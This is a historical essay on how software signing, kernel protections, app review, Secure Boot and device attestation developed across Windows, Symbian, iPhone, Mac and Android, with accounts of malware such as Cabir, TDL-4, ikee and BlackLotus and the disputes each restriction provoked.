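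Malware that could change the table could insert its own routine, which called the original and then removed the malware's files from the list before an antivirus scanner received it. Programmers call software that hides this way a rootkit. In 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich found one on his own PC that had come from a Sony BMG music CD. It was meant for copy protection, but it hid every file whose name began with "$sys$", so virus writers could use it to hide their own files.

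Drivers were the usual way into the kernel, because many of them run there. Windows XP warned about unsigned drivers but let the owner continue. Microsoft was reluctant to go further on existing PCs, where people depended on old drivers. The move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors gave it a chance to do so, since 64-bit Windows needed new drivers anyway.

Microsoft introduced two restrictions on kernel code in 64-bit Windows. Kernel Patch Protection, usually known as PatchGuard, arrived in 2005. It checks the kernel's code and important tables at irregular intervals and deliberately crashes the computer if it finds a change. Because PatchGuard runs at the same privilege level as the code it looks for, a skilled attacker can disable it, and researchers published ways to do so within a year. The 64-bit versions of Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, also refused to load any kernel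 driver without a valid signature from a publisher certified by an authority Microsoft recognised.

The signing rule used the same kind of signature as Authenticode, but an ordinary user could no longer click through a warning. An owner could still switch the check off for one session from the startup menu, or put Windows into a test mode meant for developers. At first, companies could sign their own drivers once they had bought a certificate. From 2016, Microsoft made the final decision on new drivers instead of several certificate authorities. These drivers needed Microsoft's own signature to load on fresh installations of Windows 10 that used Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the PC.

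### The antivirus companies' protest

PatchGuard also stopped antivirus companies from altering the kernel, which many had done to intercept suspicious actions. Symantec and McAfee, the two largest, protested in 2006, and McAfee took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that October. They argued that Microsoft was shutting out the companies that protected Windows just as it had begun selling its own security product, OneCare. Microsoft replied that the same rule applied to OneCare and that attackers would use any exception for antivirus software. Some smaller rivals, including Sophos, said their products could work without altering the kernel.

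The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 for abusing its dominance and was examining Vista. In October 2006 Microsoft offered a compromise. It would keep PatchGuard but create documented interfaces that let security products receive notifications from the kernel about events such as a program starting, and in some cases block those events. It also agreed to let rivals' products suppress duplicate alerts from Windows' own security panel. The first of the new kernel interfaces arrived in a 2008 Vista update. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission that outside security products could use the same Windows interfaces as Microsoft's own products.

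Security companies had lost the freedom to change the kernel as they wished, but they could still run drivers inside it.

### CrowdStrike

That access led to crashes on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection rules for its Falcon software. One rule required Falcon's driver to examine a twenty-first value, but the software supplied only twenty, so the driver read past the end of the list. The same error in an ordinary program would have closed only that program, but because the driver ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows.

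Falcon's driver loads as the PC starts, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then staff often had to go to each computer, start it in a recovery mode and delete the file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, which was less than 1% of Windows computers but included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

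Driver signing could not have prevented this failure, because Microsoft had tested and signed only the driver. CrowdStrike sent the rules separately, several times a day, without Microsoft's review. Testing every rule file would have caught the mistake but delayed protection against new attacks.

Microsoft partly blamed its 2009 promise, saying it could not close Windows as Apple had closed the Mac, where security products had been moving out of the kernel since 2019. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its own design and had never raised the security concern with it. The promise required Microsoft to treat rival security products the same as its own, so it could remove rivals' products from the kernel if Defender gave up the same privileges.

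Microsoft chose to build an alternative. It met with security companies in September 2024 and announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative that November. In June 2025 it said that selected companies, including CrowdStrike, would receive a private preview of a platform that would let security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary programs. A faulty update could then crash the security product without crashing the whole computer.

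The preview did not require any company to leave the kernel. Some wanted to keep kernel access because malware can more easily shut down a product that runs as an ordinary program, and such a product can monitor only what Microsoft's interfaces report. ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, had said after the September meeting that kernel access must remain available. Companies that leave the kernel will depend on interfaces designed by Microsoft, which also competes with them.

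## 2004 to 2010: phone viruses, the iPhone and the App Store

Microsoft could tighten Windows security only slowly, because its customers depended on existing programs and drivers. Smartphone makers had much less old software to support, and the telephone companies that sold the phones were used to deciding what connected to their networks. So when viruses reached phones, the makers could restrict software more tightly than Microsoft had.

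### Cabir and Commwarrior

Cabir, the first worm to spread between mobile phones, appeared in June 2004. It infected phones that ran Symbian, then the most common smartphone operating system, but only models with Nokia's Series 60 software. *Throwback Thursday* (Ferrie and Ször, 2004) traces this limit to an interface component the worm used. An infected phone looked for others within about ten metres over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and offered them a copy of the worm.

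A hobbyist group called 29A wrote Cabir to show that a phone worm was possible, and Kaspersky's *Viruses move to mobile phones* (2004) reported no known harm. *Status of cell phone malware in 2007* (Hypponen, 2007) reports that the worm's author posted it on a website and that someone released it in Southeast Asia within weeks. Hypponen was head of research at the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure. Its staff studied infected phones in the bomb shelter under their office while a colleague guarded the door, so that the worm could not spread to a passing phone.

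The owner of the receiving phone had to accept the file. Victims told F-Secure that they had first chosen "No", but the prompt reappeared too quickly for them to reach the menu that switched Bluetooth off. Walking out of range would have stopped the prompts, but few realised this. A later worm, Commwarrior, also spread through picture messages, which could reach a phone anywhere. It caused serious trouble for network operators until they installed filters.

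By 2007 researchers had counted more than 350 phone viruses, about as many as the PC had three years after Brain. Every one relied on persuading the owner to install it, and none exploited a security flaw. Some had begun to make money, since a phone, unlike a PC, has a billing system built in. The Viver programs of May 2007 posed as useful tools and sent text messages to premium-rate numbers, as often as every five minutes and at up to $7 each, which could cost the owner $84 an hour.

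Hypponen still called phone malware little more than a nuisance, although F-Secure sold protection against it. Other companies were less careful. In 2009 SMobile Systems announced that one smartphone in 63 carried malware or spyware. Craig H (2009), in *Mobile Malware "Study": Not News*, found that the figure came from 31 infected phones among 1,958, most of them obsolete models, and that all 1,958 belonged to customers of SMobile's own malware detection service. The writer, Craig Heath, ran security at Symbian and had a reputation to defend, but his objection to the sample is sound.

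### Symbian's permissions and signatures

Symbian's response to phone viruses had two parts, both under way before the Cabir worm appeared. Symbian Signed, a scheme for testing and signing apps, opened on 18 May 2004, a month before Cabir. Craig H (2009) recalls in *Happy Birthday Symbian Signed!* that Nokia and Sony Ericsson, two of Symbian's owners, wanted a shared quality mark, and that security was not a main goal. Network operators wanted assurance that apps would not crash their networks, and some participants wanted to reject offensive content. Symbian decided to test whether an app could damage other things on the phone, and would sign one that was "useless, confusing and rude". Developers could still sell apps without having them signed.

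The second part, platform security, limited what each app could do. Its designers were well into the work by early 2002, as Craig H notes in *The Symbian Signed Story, Part 2* (2009). Phone viruses did not prompt this work, but they made it easier to sell. Craig H writes in *The Symbian Signed Story, Part 3* (2009) that it is hard to persuade customers that a threat is imminent until they have experienced it.

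Symbian divided a phone's sensitive functions into twenty permissions, called capabilities, and every running program had a fixed list of those it held. *Symbian OS platform security model* (Li, Reshetova and Aura, 2010) gives the example of an app dialing a number. The app sends a request to the part of the system that handles calls, which looks up the app's list in the kernel and dials only if the list includes the permission for network services. Each app also had a private folder that other ordinary apps could not open.

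Owners could grant six of Symbian's twenty permissions themselves, including those for making calls, using the camera and reading personal data. Seven more, such as the power to simulate key presses, needed a signature the phone already trusted. Six others needed the phone maker's approval, and Symbian reserved the last for the core of the system. During installation, the phone checked the app's signature to determine which permissions it allowed, then asked the owner about any others that owners could grant. The number of permissions was a compromise, because a separate one for every function would have meant more than a thousand. But having only twenty meant that a music player that needed the owner's songs could also read the owner's documents.

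Owners could therefore still install unsigned apps from anywhere, as long as those apps needed only the six basic permissions. From March 2006, when the first phones with platform security went on sale, developers whose apps needed more permissions had to pay for certification. The fees went to VeriSign and other outside companies, not to Symbian. The cost of getting a first complex app signed fell from well over $1,000 in 2004 to a little over $200 by 2010, according to Craig H's *The Symbian Signed Story, Part 4* (2010). A developer commenting on that post complained of waiting months, sometimes nearly a year, for the rights just to move an existing product to the new phones, while companies with long ties to the phone makers got ahead.

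Security was one of several purposes of app signing. *Symbian Signed basics* (Wood, 2008), an account by a Symbian executive, lists possible reasons for signing schemes, including protecting users from malware and protecting network operators from losing revenue to cheaper outside apps. Another was to keep operators from banning outside apps altogether, so signing was partly a concession that kept phones open to them. Slides by Ekberg (2009), of Nokia, add that regulation, the practice of locking phones to particular operators, and users' expectations had pushed phone makers toward built-in security for years.

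Many owners disliked the permission check. In a poll on a Chinese forum for users of Nokia's N95, more than 70% of 1,127 respondents said they wanted to disable it or had already done so, often to install an app that Symbian had not certified. The poll shows that some owners would give up the protection for one app they wanted, though forum enthusiasts are not typical owners.

### A worm with a valid signature

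In late 2007, Symbian responded to developers' complaints by introducing Express Signed, which cut the signing fee from $300 or $400 to $20. Developers declared that they had tested their own apps, and an outside company audited only a sample after signing. An automatic virus scan still checked every submission, but it could miss new malware, and Symbian was signing more than 2,000 apps a month, according to Cert-IST's *YXES the botnet that weakens Symbian signing process* (2009).

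In February 2009 a worm called Yxe appeared with a valid Symbian signature, probably obtained through Express Signed. A variant named Sexy Space attracted wide attention that July. Victims received a text message from a friend's phone with a link to an installation file. Because Symbian had signed the file, the phone showed no security warning and asked only whether to install it. The worm then sent the phone's identity number and other details to its creators and texted everyone in the contact list. F-Secure calculated that at five cents a message, an owner with 500 contacts would pay $25.

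Symbian revoked the certificates, which named three Chinese companies, but many phones did not detect the revocation. Phone makers often switched off the check for revoked certificates because it used data that customers might have to pay for, as Craig H explains in *Signed Malware, Revoked* (2009). Because of a human mistake, Symbian's server also failed to report the revocation properly at first. F-Secure advised owners to make the check compulsory, while Craig H advised against this because it would block apps signed outside Symbian's scheme. The false Microsoft certificates of 2001 had exposed the same weakness, and Symbian was far less able than Microsoft to send a correction to every device.

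F-Secure had very few confirmed reports of the worm, mostly from China and the Middle East. But *Symbian admits Trojan slip-up* (Espiner, 2009) reports that Symbian acknowledged its signing process needed improvement. The failure came from the people and procedures that decided what to sign, while the permission system worked as designed. It followed directly from making signing cheap enough for small developers.

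### The iPhone before the App Store

Apple was stricter at first, and nobody outside the company could add programs to the iPhone when it was introduced in January 2007. "We define everything that is on the phone," Steve Jobs told The New York Times, but he said Apple might later sell extra programs in a "controlled environment", according to MacRumors' *Apple iPhone Apps Coming But Limited* (2007). He told Newsweek that the carrier Cingular did not want one faulty app to bring down its West Coast network, according to a forum thread, *What Steve Jobs originally thought about 3rd party apps on the iPhone*.

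Phil Schiller, Apple's marketing chief, later gave a more practical reason, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Phil Schiller on the Original iPhone's Launch* (2017). He said Apple's staff had argued over whether the phone should be open like the Macintosh or closed like the iPod, until the engineers realised they could not finish an open system in time. According to Schiller, Jobs then settled the debate but did not rule out changing the decision later.

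In June 2007 Apple suggested that developers write web apps, programs that run inside the phone's browser. These were a poor substitute for native apps, which people install on the phone itself. Native apps are faster and use less memory, according to testimony by Scott Forstall, who had led the iPhone's software, that Epic Games (2021) cited in its later lawsuit against Apple. Schiller and Arthur Levinson, a member of Apple's board, both pressed Jobs to allow them. Meanwhile, programmers found ways to install native apps at the risk of ruining their phones, and Apple spent weeks trying to stop them, as Elmer-DeWitt (2007) describes in *Steve Jobs*.

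On 17 October 2007 Jobs gave in and announced that Apple would release a software development kit, the tools for writing native apps. *Steve Jobs's iPhone SDK Letter* (TidBITS, 2007) reproduces the announcement. The kit would not come out until February 2008 because Apple was trying to do "two diametrically opposed things at once": give developers an open platform and protect users from viruses, malware and attacks on their privacy. Jobs wrote that serious viruses had already struck other phones, some spreading "silently" over the network, and that the iPhone would be a highly visible target. He called Nokia's requirement that apps be digitally signed on some of its newest phones "a step in the right direction".

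The letter overstated the danger. The phone viruses known that year all needed the owner's consent, so none had spread silently as Slammer had. Jobs was more accurate about the future, since phones were becoming small computers and the PC's history suggested that malware would follow. But the order of events matters for Zittrain's argument that fear closes open machines. Apple had closed the iPhone nine months earlier, citing reliability and the network. It brought up malware only when demand for apps from customers and developers led it to open the phone partway.

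### One app's path onto the phone

Apple released the iPhone development kit in March 2008 and opened the App Store that July with about 500 apps. A developer could use the kit to write, for example, an app that let birdwatchers record where they had seen each species.

The developer first had to get an account, which cost $99 a year, and accept Apple's licence agreement. Apple could be slow to process applications. In a December 2008 comment on Wood's post, a developer who had put more than 100 apps through Symbian Signed wrote that Apple's approval had taken four months, while the equivalent at Symbian took less than a week.

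Next, the developer needed a certificate. The developer's Mac generated a private key and a public key and sent the public key to Apple, which returned a certificate tying that key to the developer's account. To test the app on a real phone, the developer also needed a provisioning profile, an Apple-signed file listing the app, the certificate and the phones allowed to run it, up to 100 a year. Someone writing a PC program could test it on any PC without permission.

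The developer then signed the finished app and sent it to Apple for review. Reviewers checked whether it crashed, used functions that Apple reserved for itself or had unacceptable content. Jobs had said in March that Apple would refuse apps that were pornographic, malicious, illegal or too heavy on the network, along with anything "unforeseen". Apple published no full review guidelines until September 2010, so for two years developers often learned a rule by breaking it. Some bad apps got past the reviewers in later years.

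If Apple approved the birdwatching app, it replaced the developer's signature with its own and encrypted the program so that only accounts that had obtained it could run it. Apple's signature covered a list of hashes, one for each four-kilobyte block of the program. When a user opened the app, the iPhone's kernel checked that the signature led back to Apple. As each block loaded into memory, the kernel computed its hash and stopped the app if it didn't match the one on the list. The kernel also blocked apps from running instructions they had written into memory themselves, so an app could not pass review and then download a different program to run in its place.

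While running, the app stayed in a sandbox. It could read and write files in its own folder but not in any other app's, and it had to ask the user before it could learn the phone's location. Symbian's developers had to justify each extra permission, whereas Apple gave nearly all outside apps the same modest set. Apple's approach was simpler, but it could be too generous, since until 2012 any app could read the owner's whole address book without asking. It could also be too strict, and the developer who commented on Wood's post complained that iPhone apps could not run in the background, use Bluetooth or make internet calls.

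Apple kept some control over apps after they were published. Apple's filing for its trial against Epic (Apple, 2021) lists privacy and security checks that continue once an app is on sale. Apple could withdraw an app from the store, which stopped new downloads, or revoke a developer's certificate. In August 2008 Jobs confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that Apple could also disable an app on phones that already had it, and said he hoped it would never have to.

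Internet Explorer had let users run an unsigned ActiveX control if they lowered a setting, and Symbian had let owners grant six permissions. The iPhone gave owners no such choice. Phone viruses had spread by getting people to press "Yes", and Apple's design removed that step. But only Apple held the key used to approve software. Owners who wanted other software could use web apps, pay $99 a year to load programs they had built themselves, or jailbreak the phone. Zittrain wrote in 2008, as Apple released its software development kit, that the company was trying to gain from outsiders' work while keeping "control by and security through Apple", and the requirement to register was close to the "license to code" he had foreseen.

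### Safety, networks and money

The carriers had a clear interest in these limits. Cingular, soon renamed AT&T, was the iPhone's only US carrier under a multi-year partnership (Apple, 2007). Apple had reason to please the carrier because Apple received about $10 a month from each iPhone customer's bill, according to a Wired article recommended in *A must read* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008). The fear for the network also had some basis, since the iPhone had tripled AT&T's data traffic in cities such as New York and San Francisco, according to the same article.

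But carriers wanted to protect their prices as well as their networks. In August 2009 Apple told the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, that its contract with AT&T barred it from allowing internet calls over AT&T's mobile network without the carrier's permission. Such calls carry no malware, but they competed with the calling minutes AT&T sold. AT&T dropped its objection that October, but Apple kept the app review that had enforced it.

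From the start, Apple kept 30% of what customers paid for apps in the App Store, which Jobs said in March 2008 would cover the cost of running it. Customers spent about $30 million in the first month, so Apple's share was about $9 million, very little next to its revenue of roughly $7.5 billion in the previous quarter. Commissions cannot explain why Apple closed the phone in 2007, when there was no store, and they probably explain little of the 2008 design. They later became a strong reason to keep that design. In its *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the rate had largely stayed the same since 2008, and that Apple justified its control by privacy, security and earning money from its intellectual property. The court also found evidence that customers valued the privacy and security.

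Security was a genuine motive for signatures, the sandbox and the power to disable an app, but it does not explain the bans on pornography and internet calls or the rule that every app must come through one store. Symbian phones already used signatures and permissions, while several companies tested apps and owners could install them from wherever they liked. The risks of that looser arrangement became clear with Yxe, but only after Apple had made its choice.

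### Jailbreaking and ikee

Owners who wanted more than Apple offered could jailbreak the phone, which means removing the maker's restrictions. They usually did this by exploiting a security flaw to switch off the kernel's signature check, and could then install programs from unofficial sources. The best known of these sources, Cydia, opened in early 2008, several months before the App Store.

Many jailbreakers also installed SSH, a standard program for controlling a computer remotely. Apple had given the most powerful account on every iPhone the same password, "alpine". This did little harm on an unmodified phone, which had no program running that accepted remote logins. On a jailbroken phone with SSH, anyone who knew the password could take control unless the owner had changed it. Early in November 2009, a Dutch teenager used the password in a brief extortion attempt, as Prince (2009) reports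 in *First iPhone Worm Hits Australia with Pop Singer in Tow*.

Days later Ashley Towns, a programmer in Wollongong, Australia, wrote a worm called ikee that did the same thing automatically. According to LWN, a Linux news site, it tried the internet addresses that the iPhone's Australian carrier assigned to customers, looked for iPhones that accepted SSH logins, entered "alpine" and copied itself across. On each new phone it replaced the wallpaper with a picture of the 1980s singer Rick Astley and began searching again. *First iPhone worm discovered* (Cluley) reported no confirmed cases outside Australia. *Symantec Spots Worm Targeting Jailbroken Apple iPhones* (Prince, 2009) describes a second worm, found later that month, that used the same password and could reportedly steal data and let an attacker control the phone.

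Supporters of Apple's restrictions had an obvious argument in ikee. Months earlier Apple had told the US Copyright Office, which was considering whether to permit jailbreaking, that jailbroken phones endangered their owners and could even disrupt cell towers. The first iPhone worms didn't disrupt any towers, but they infected only jailbroken phones. An unmodified iPhone gave them no way to log in, and its kernel would not have run them anyway.

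Jailbreakers replied that Apple's restrictions had little to do with the worm. Apple had chosen the shared password, and an owner could stop the worm in a minute by changing it. Towns said he had wanted to warn people who had not changed theirs. LWN questioned whether the jailbreaking community had behaved responsibly, since the people who made it easy to remove the restrictions had not made sure that users changed the password.

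Both arguments are right about part of the cause. The worm needed both Apple's default password and the SSH software that jailbreakers had installed. App review played no role, because ikee didn't spread through the App Store. Apple could also have reduced the danger by offering a supported way to run outside software, which might have required a new password and kept the sandbox. Without one, an owner who wanted just one unapproved app had to jailbreak the phone, which turned off the signature check for every program, including worms.

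## 2010 to 2026: startup locks and approval checks on PCs, Macs and phones

An iPhone checks Apple's signature on each piece of software it loads at startup, beginning from code built into the chip. A PC of 2010 made no such check before loading Windows. Its startup program, the BIOS, ran whatever code it found in the first sector of the disk, known as the master boot record. This gap became more useful to criminals once 64-bit Windows blocked unsigned drivers, because malware that started before Windows could turn off the block.

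### Malware that starts first

*Exposing Bootkits With BIOS Emulation* (Haukli, 2014) identifies TDL-4, which appeared in 2010, as the first rootkit to get into the kernel of 64-bit Windows. TDL-4 put its own code in the master boot record and took over the routine that read from the disk. When Windows loaded a small debugging file, it received the malware's version, which loaded an unsigned driver. TDL-4 also changed a startup setting so that Windows skipped its signature checks.

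Antivirus programs struggled to detect this type of malware, called a bootkit. Securelist, the antivirus company Kaspersky's research site, noted that TDL-4 encrypted its startup code only crudely, yet small changes to the encryption fooled most scanners. Kaspersky counted about 4.5 million computers infected with TDL-4 in the first three months of 2011.

According to the summary of a 2011 conference talk, *Modern bootkit trends*, bootkits revived the techniques of DOS boot viruses such as Brain because nothing else could run before the kernel. Driver signing had worked well enough to push attackers to an earlier stage of startup, where Windows could not stop them.

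### Secure Boot and its keys

PC makers were then replacing the BIOS with newer startup software called UEFI. An industry forum maintains the UEFI specification, which included an optional check called Secure Boot. Microsoft required PCs certified for Windows 8 to ship with Secure Boot switched on. Mangefeste gave Microsoft's reason in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI* in September 2011: malware increasingly attacked the startup path, where it could prevent antivirus software from loading.

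Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key is at the top and usually belongs to the company that built the PC. Its holder can change a list of Key Enrollment Keys, which normally includes one of Microsoft's and may include the PC maker's. Anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key can change two more lists: the certificates whose software is allowed to start, and the software that is blocked.

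When a Windows laptop starts, the firmware (the software built into the machine) first checks the code on components such as the graphics card. It then checks the Windows bootloader, which must have a signature from an allowed certificate and must not appear on the disallowed list. The bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel loads antivirus drivers before other outside drivers. A PC with Secure Boot on would block TDL-4's startup code because it lacked a trusted signature.

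Microsoft's Key Enrollment Key lets it approve or ban startup software on nearly every PC sold with Windows. PC makers could add other companies' certificates to the allowed list, but developers could count only on Microsoft's being there.

### The Linux dispute

Matthew Garrett, a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, learned of the Windows 8 rule at a conference in 2011, according to Edge (2012), in *LSS*. None of the many versions of Linux, called distributions, had a key in PC firmware, so a PC would not start Linux if its maker installed only Microsoft's keys and offered no way to switch off the check. Garrett, who blogs as mjg59, argued in *Management of UEFI secure booting* that Secure Boot was valuable but that owners had to be able to manage their own keys.

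Microsoft replied that the customer was in control. Mangefeste showed a Samsung tablet with an off switch in its firmware, but wrote that PC makers were free to choose how to support this. Microsoft's certification rules of December 2011 went further. They required makers of ordinary PCs, which use x86 processors from Intel or AMD, to let a person at the machine switch Secure Boot off and to let owners change the keys. mjg59 noted that an owner could delete even Microsoft's keys. The rules did not allow programs to switch off the check, because malware would then do so.

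The rules were the reverse for devices with ARM processors, which were common in tablets. *Windows 8 'Secure Boot' Issue Could Apply Only to ARM Hardware* (Mackie, 2012) quotes them: "Disabling Secure MUST NOT be possible on ARM systems." Security does not explain the difference, because a bootkit is no less harmful on a tablet. According to Mackie, the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free-software projects, guessed that the same rule on x86 machines would have angered customers who wanted to run Windows XP or 7 on them, whereas no earlier version of Windows existed for these ARM devices.

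Windows RT, the edition of Windows for ARM processors, went on sale in October 2012. Its owners could not install another operating system or ordinary Windows programs, only apps from Microsoft's store. In 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million, mostly because of unsold RT tablets. Hackaday's *What Happened To Running What You Wanted On Your Own Machine?* adds that Windows 10 S, a later edition with a similar restriction, also attracted few users. But people were buying tens of millions of equally locked iPads at the time, so Windows RT probably failed because it looked like Windows but could not run the programs people owned Windows for, rather than because of the lock alone.

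### How shim works

Linux distributions needed a way to start on x86 PCs that had Secure Boot on. They could tell users to switch it off, but Linux Magazine's *UEFI Developments* quotes the objection that this would restrict Linux to more technically skilled people. Or they could pay Microsoft a one-off $99 fee for access to its signing service, which Garrett called "probably the least worst" choice for Fedora, a distribution that Red Hat sponsors (quoted in Edward M, 2012, *Need more info*).

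Microsoft would then have had to sign every update to Fedora's bootloader and kernel. To avoid this, the developers wrote a small first loader, called shim, that seldom needs to change. mjg59 explained in October 2012 how a Linux PC starts with it:

1. The firmware finds Microsoft's signature on shim and runs it.
2. Shim contains a public key that belongs to the distribution, and uses it to check the main bootloader.
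3. The bootloader starts the kernel only if the kernel has a valid signature.
4. The kernel accepts only signed add-on modules and blocks programs from controlling the hardware directly. Otherwise an attacker could start a genuine Linux system and use it to launch a doctored copy of another one.

Owners can add their own keys by entering a password while Linux is running, restarting the computer, and confirming the request with the same password before the system loads. Malware can make the request but cannot confirm it. Owners can also tell shim to stop checking signatures.

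Red Hat defended the arrangement in 2012 in *UEFI secure boot*, which dismissed "conspiracy theorists" and called Microsoft's scheme a good-faith initiative. Microsoft still reserves the right to refuse any submission, according to kevintremblay (2021), *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements*, as updated in October 2025. A shim that starts an open-source bootloader must first pass a separate review board. Microsoft will not sign code under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, because that licence might let people demand the signing keys. The usual Linux bootloader, GRUB 2, has this licence, so Microsoft signs shim and the distribution signs GRUB.

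In 2015, Microsoft stopped requiring makers of Windows 10 PCs to let owners switch off Secure Boot. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Windows 10 secure boot ruling spells trouble for Linux lovers, dual-booters* predicted that this would make Linux much harder to install, but that seems not to have happened. *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux*, a long-running guide, reported no known case of a maker removing the switch from x86 PCs. Windows 11 requires only that a PC be capable of Secure Boot, and Microsoft's *Windows 11 and Secure Boot* explains how to turn it off. Owners who do so cannot play Battlefield 6, a game released in October 2025, because its publisher requires Secure Boot to stop players from cheating.

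### BlackLotus and the expired certificates

In October 2022 a seller on hacking forums offered a bootkit called BlackLotus for $5,000. In March 2023 the antivirus company ESET confirmed that the bootkit could get past Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC.

To install BlackLotus, an attacker who already had administrator rights copied an old Windows bootloader onto the PC. Microsoft had signed this bootloader and fixed a flaw in it in January 2022, but had not put the old version on the disallowed list, so the firmware still accepted it. The flaw let the attacker add a key directly to shim's list, without the password or the prompt. From then on, a genuine Microsoft-signed copy of shim started the bootkit, which could turn off BitLocker and Microsoft's antivirus software.

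Banning the old bootloaders would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped older recovery disks and backups from starting. Microsoft released the ban in May 2023 but left it off by default because it was unwilling to risk breaking its customers' PCs. It could reach those PCs, whereas Symbian's revocations had failed because many phones never checked for them.

The original certificates, which Microsoft had issued in 2011 and nearly every Windows PC carried, then began to expire. Microsoft's Key Enrollment Key certificate expired on 24 June 2026, the one used for shim and other third-party software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows bootloader on 19 October. PCs without the 2023 replacements still start and receive ordinary updates, but they cannot get new protections for the startup process, including additions to the disallowed list.

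Most PCs were due to receive the new certificates automatically. But the holder of the Platform Key, usually the PC's maker, must authorise a new Key Enrollment Key, and the maker may have stopped supporting the model. Collins (2026) reported in July, in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, that Microsoft had held back an update that failed on some devices, and that some older devices might never be able to install the latest certificate. Linux users depend on the same certificates. Microsoft says that on a PC that runs both systems, Windows updates the certificates for Linux too.

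### Gatekeeper on the Mac

In May 2011 some Mac users who clicked on image search results saw a fake virus scan, and their browser downloaded a program called MacDefender. Once installed, it opened pornographic websites to convince the owner that the Mac was infected and asked for $60 to $80 to clean it. On 31 May Apple released an update that removed MacDefender and made Macs fetch a new list of known malware every day. Within hours the criminals had a version that the list missed.

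Apple announced a different approach, Gatekeeper, in February 2012 and released it that summer. Gatekeeper checked downloaded apps the first time the owner opened them. By default it allowed apps from Apple's Mac App Store and apps signed by developers who had registered with Apple. Apple's stated reason was malicious software in general. Apple could also revoke a developer's certificate, which let it stop a harmful program before anyone had written a rule to detect it.

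As with Authenticode, a signature on a Mac app showed who had made it, but Apple had not inspected the app itself. Notarization, which Apple introduced in 2018 and began to require with macOS Catalina in 2019, added an inspection. A developer who distributes an app outside the App Store uploads each version to Apple. Apple's computers scan it for known malware and signing errors, usually within minutes, and issue a "ticket" that Gatekeeper checks for on the user's Mac. Unlike with App Store apps, Apple takes no commission on these apps and does not judge their content.

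| Change | What the developer had to do | What the owner could still do with unapproved apps |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, 2012 | Pay $99 a year, register and sign each app | Control-click an app and choose "Open", or set the Mac to allow apps from anywhere |
| macOS Sierra, 2016 | Nothing new | Control-click; the "Anywhere" setting disappeared from the menu, though a typed command brought it back |
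| Required notarization, 2019 | Upload each version to Apple for scanning | Control-click |
| macOS Sequoia, 2024 | Nothing new | Try to open the app, then approve it in System Settings |

Apple's notarization scan has missed malware. In August 2020 a student, Peter Dantini, found a notarized fake installer for Adobe's Flash Player that carried the common adware Shlayer. Apple revoked its approval, but within days the same website was offering another notarized copy. Mac owners also came to depend on Apple's servers. That November one server slowed down, and Macs around the world took minutes to open apps while they waited for it to check whether a developer's certificate was still valid.

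The 2024 change removed the Control-click shortcut, which owners had needed only the first time they opened an app. According to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024), owners now have to review security information in System Settings before they can run the app. iDownloadBlog defended the change because malware had begun prompting its victims to Control-click. Tsai (2024) collected critical reactions from developers, including Jeff Johnson's remark that Apple "keeps twisting the screw" and a complaint that Gatekeeper sometimes reported properly notarized apps as damaged.

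The defence is plausible, since a warning doesn't protect people if a fake installer can show them how to bypass it. But the same reasoning applies to every remaining override. Some criminals soon told victims to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's text-based control program, instead.

Apple restricted Macs less at startup than when owners installed apps. On Macs with Apple's own processors, which went on sale in November 2020, an owner can restart in a recovery mode, enter a password and permit a kernel that Apple has not signed. Volunteers used this to bring Linux to these Macs. The 2021 iPad Pro had the same M1 chip as the first of these Macs but offered no such choice. Apple evidently could have let iPad owners relax the startup check too, but decided not to.

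### Unlocking an Android phone

Android phones also check their software at startup, and since Android 7 in 2016 Google has required new models to refuse a modified system. Hashing several gigabytes at every start would take too long, so Android uses a tree of hashes. A four-gigabyte system contains about a million four-kilobyte blocks. Android hashes each block and packs the hashes, 128 at a time, into about 8,000 new blocks. Repeating this gives 64 blocks, and then one. At startup, the bootloader checks a signature on the hash of that last block. When the phone later reads a block of the system, it needs to check only that block and one block from each of the three levels above it.

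Many Android phones let the owner unlock the bootloader and install another operating system. Unlocking erases the owner's data, so a thief cannot read it by installing a modified system. Google's Pixel phones also let the owner add the new system's public key and lock the bootloader again. The phone then protects the new system as it did the old one.

Other makers have restricted or refused bootloader unlocking. About a decade ago, Samsung stopped allowing it on Galaxy phones sold in the United States. Huawei stopped giving out unlocking codes in 2018, citing crashes, poor battery life and risks to data after owners installed other systems. Xiaomi makes owners apply and wait. Apple has never let iPhone owners unlock the bootloader.

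GrapheneOS, a version of Android with stronger privacy and security protections, has depended on Pixels for this reason. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, reports that the GrapheneOS developers expect Google to start locking Pixel bootloaders. The developers are in an open dispute with Google, and a Motorola phone is due to support GrapheneOS in 2027.

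### How a bank can refuse a phone

An owner who can change the system may still lose access to services that run on it. Google's Play Integrity, a form of remote attestation, replaced the company's SafetyNet service, which shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). When a customer makes a payment, the bank's app can request an assessment of the phone from Google. Google returns a signed result, which the app passes to the bank's server, and the server then allows or refuses the payment.

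Google's result has three levels. A phone can reach the "basic" level with an unlocked bootloader. The "device" level requires a phone model and system that Google has certified. On Android 13 or later, it also requires proof from the hardware that the bootloader is locked and that it loaded the maker's certified system. The "strong" level adds a requirement for a security update from the past year, but only on Android 13 or later.

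GrapheneOS reaches only the basic level, even if the owner has locked the bootloader again and installed every update, because Google has not certified the system. The bank chooses which level to require, and Google decides which systems to certify.

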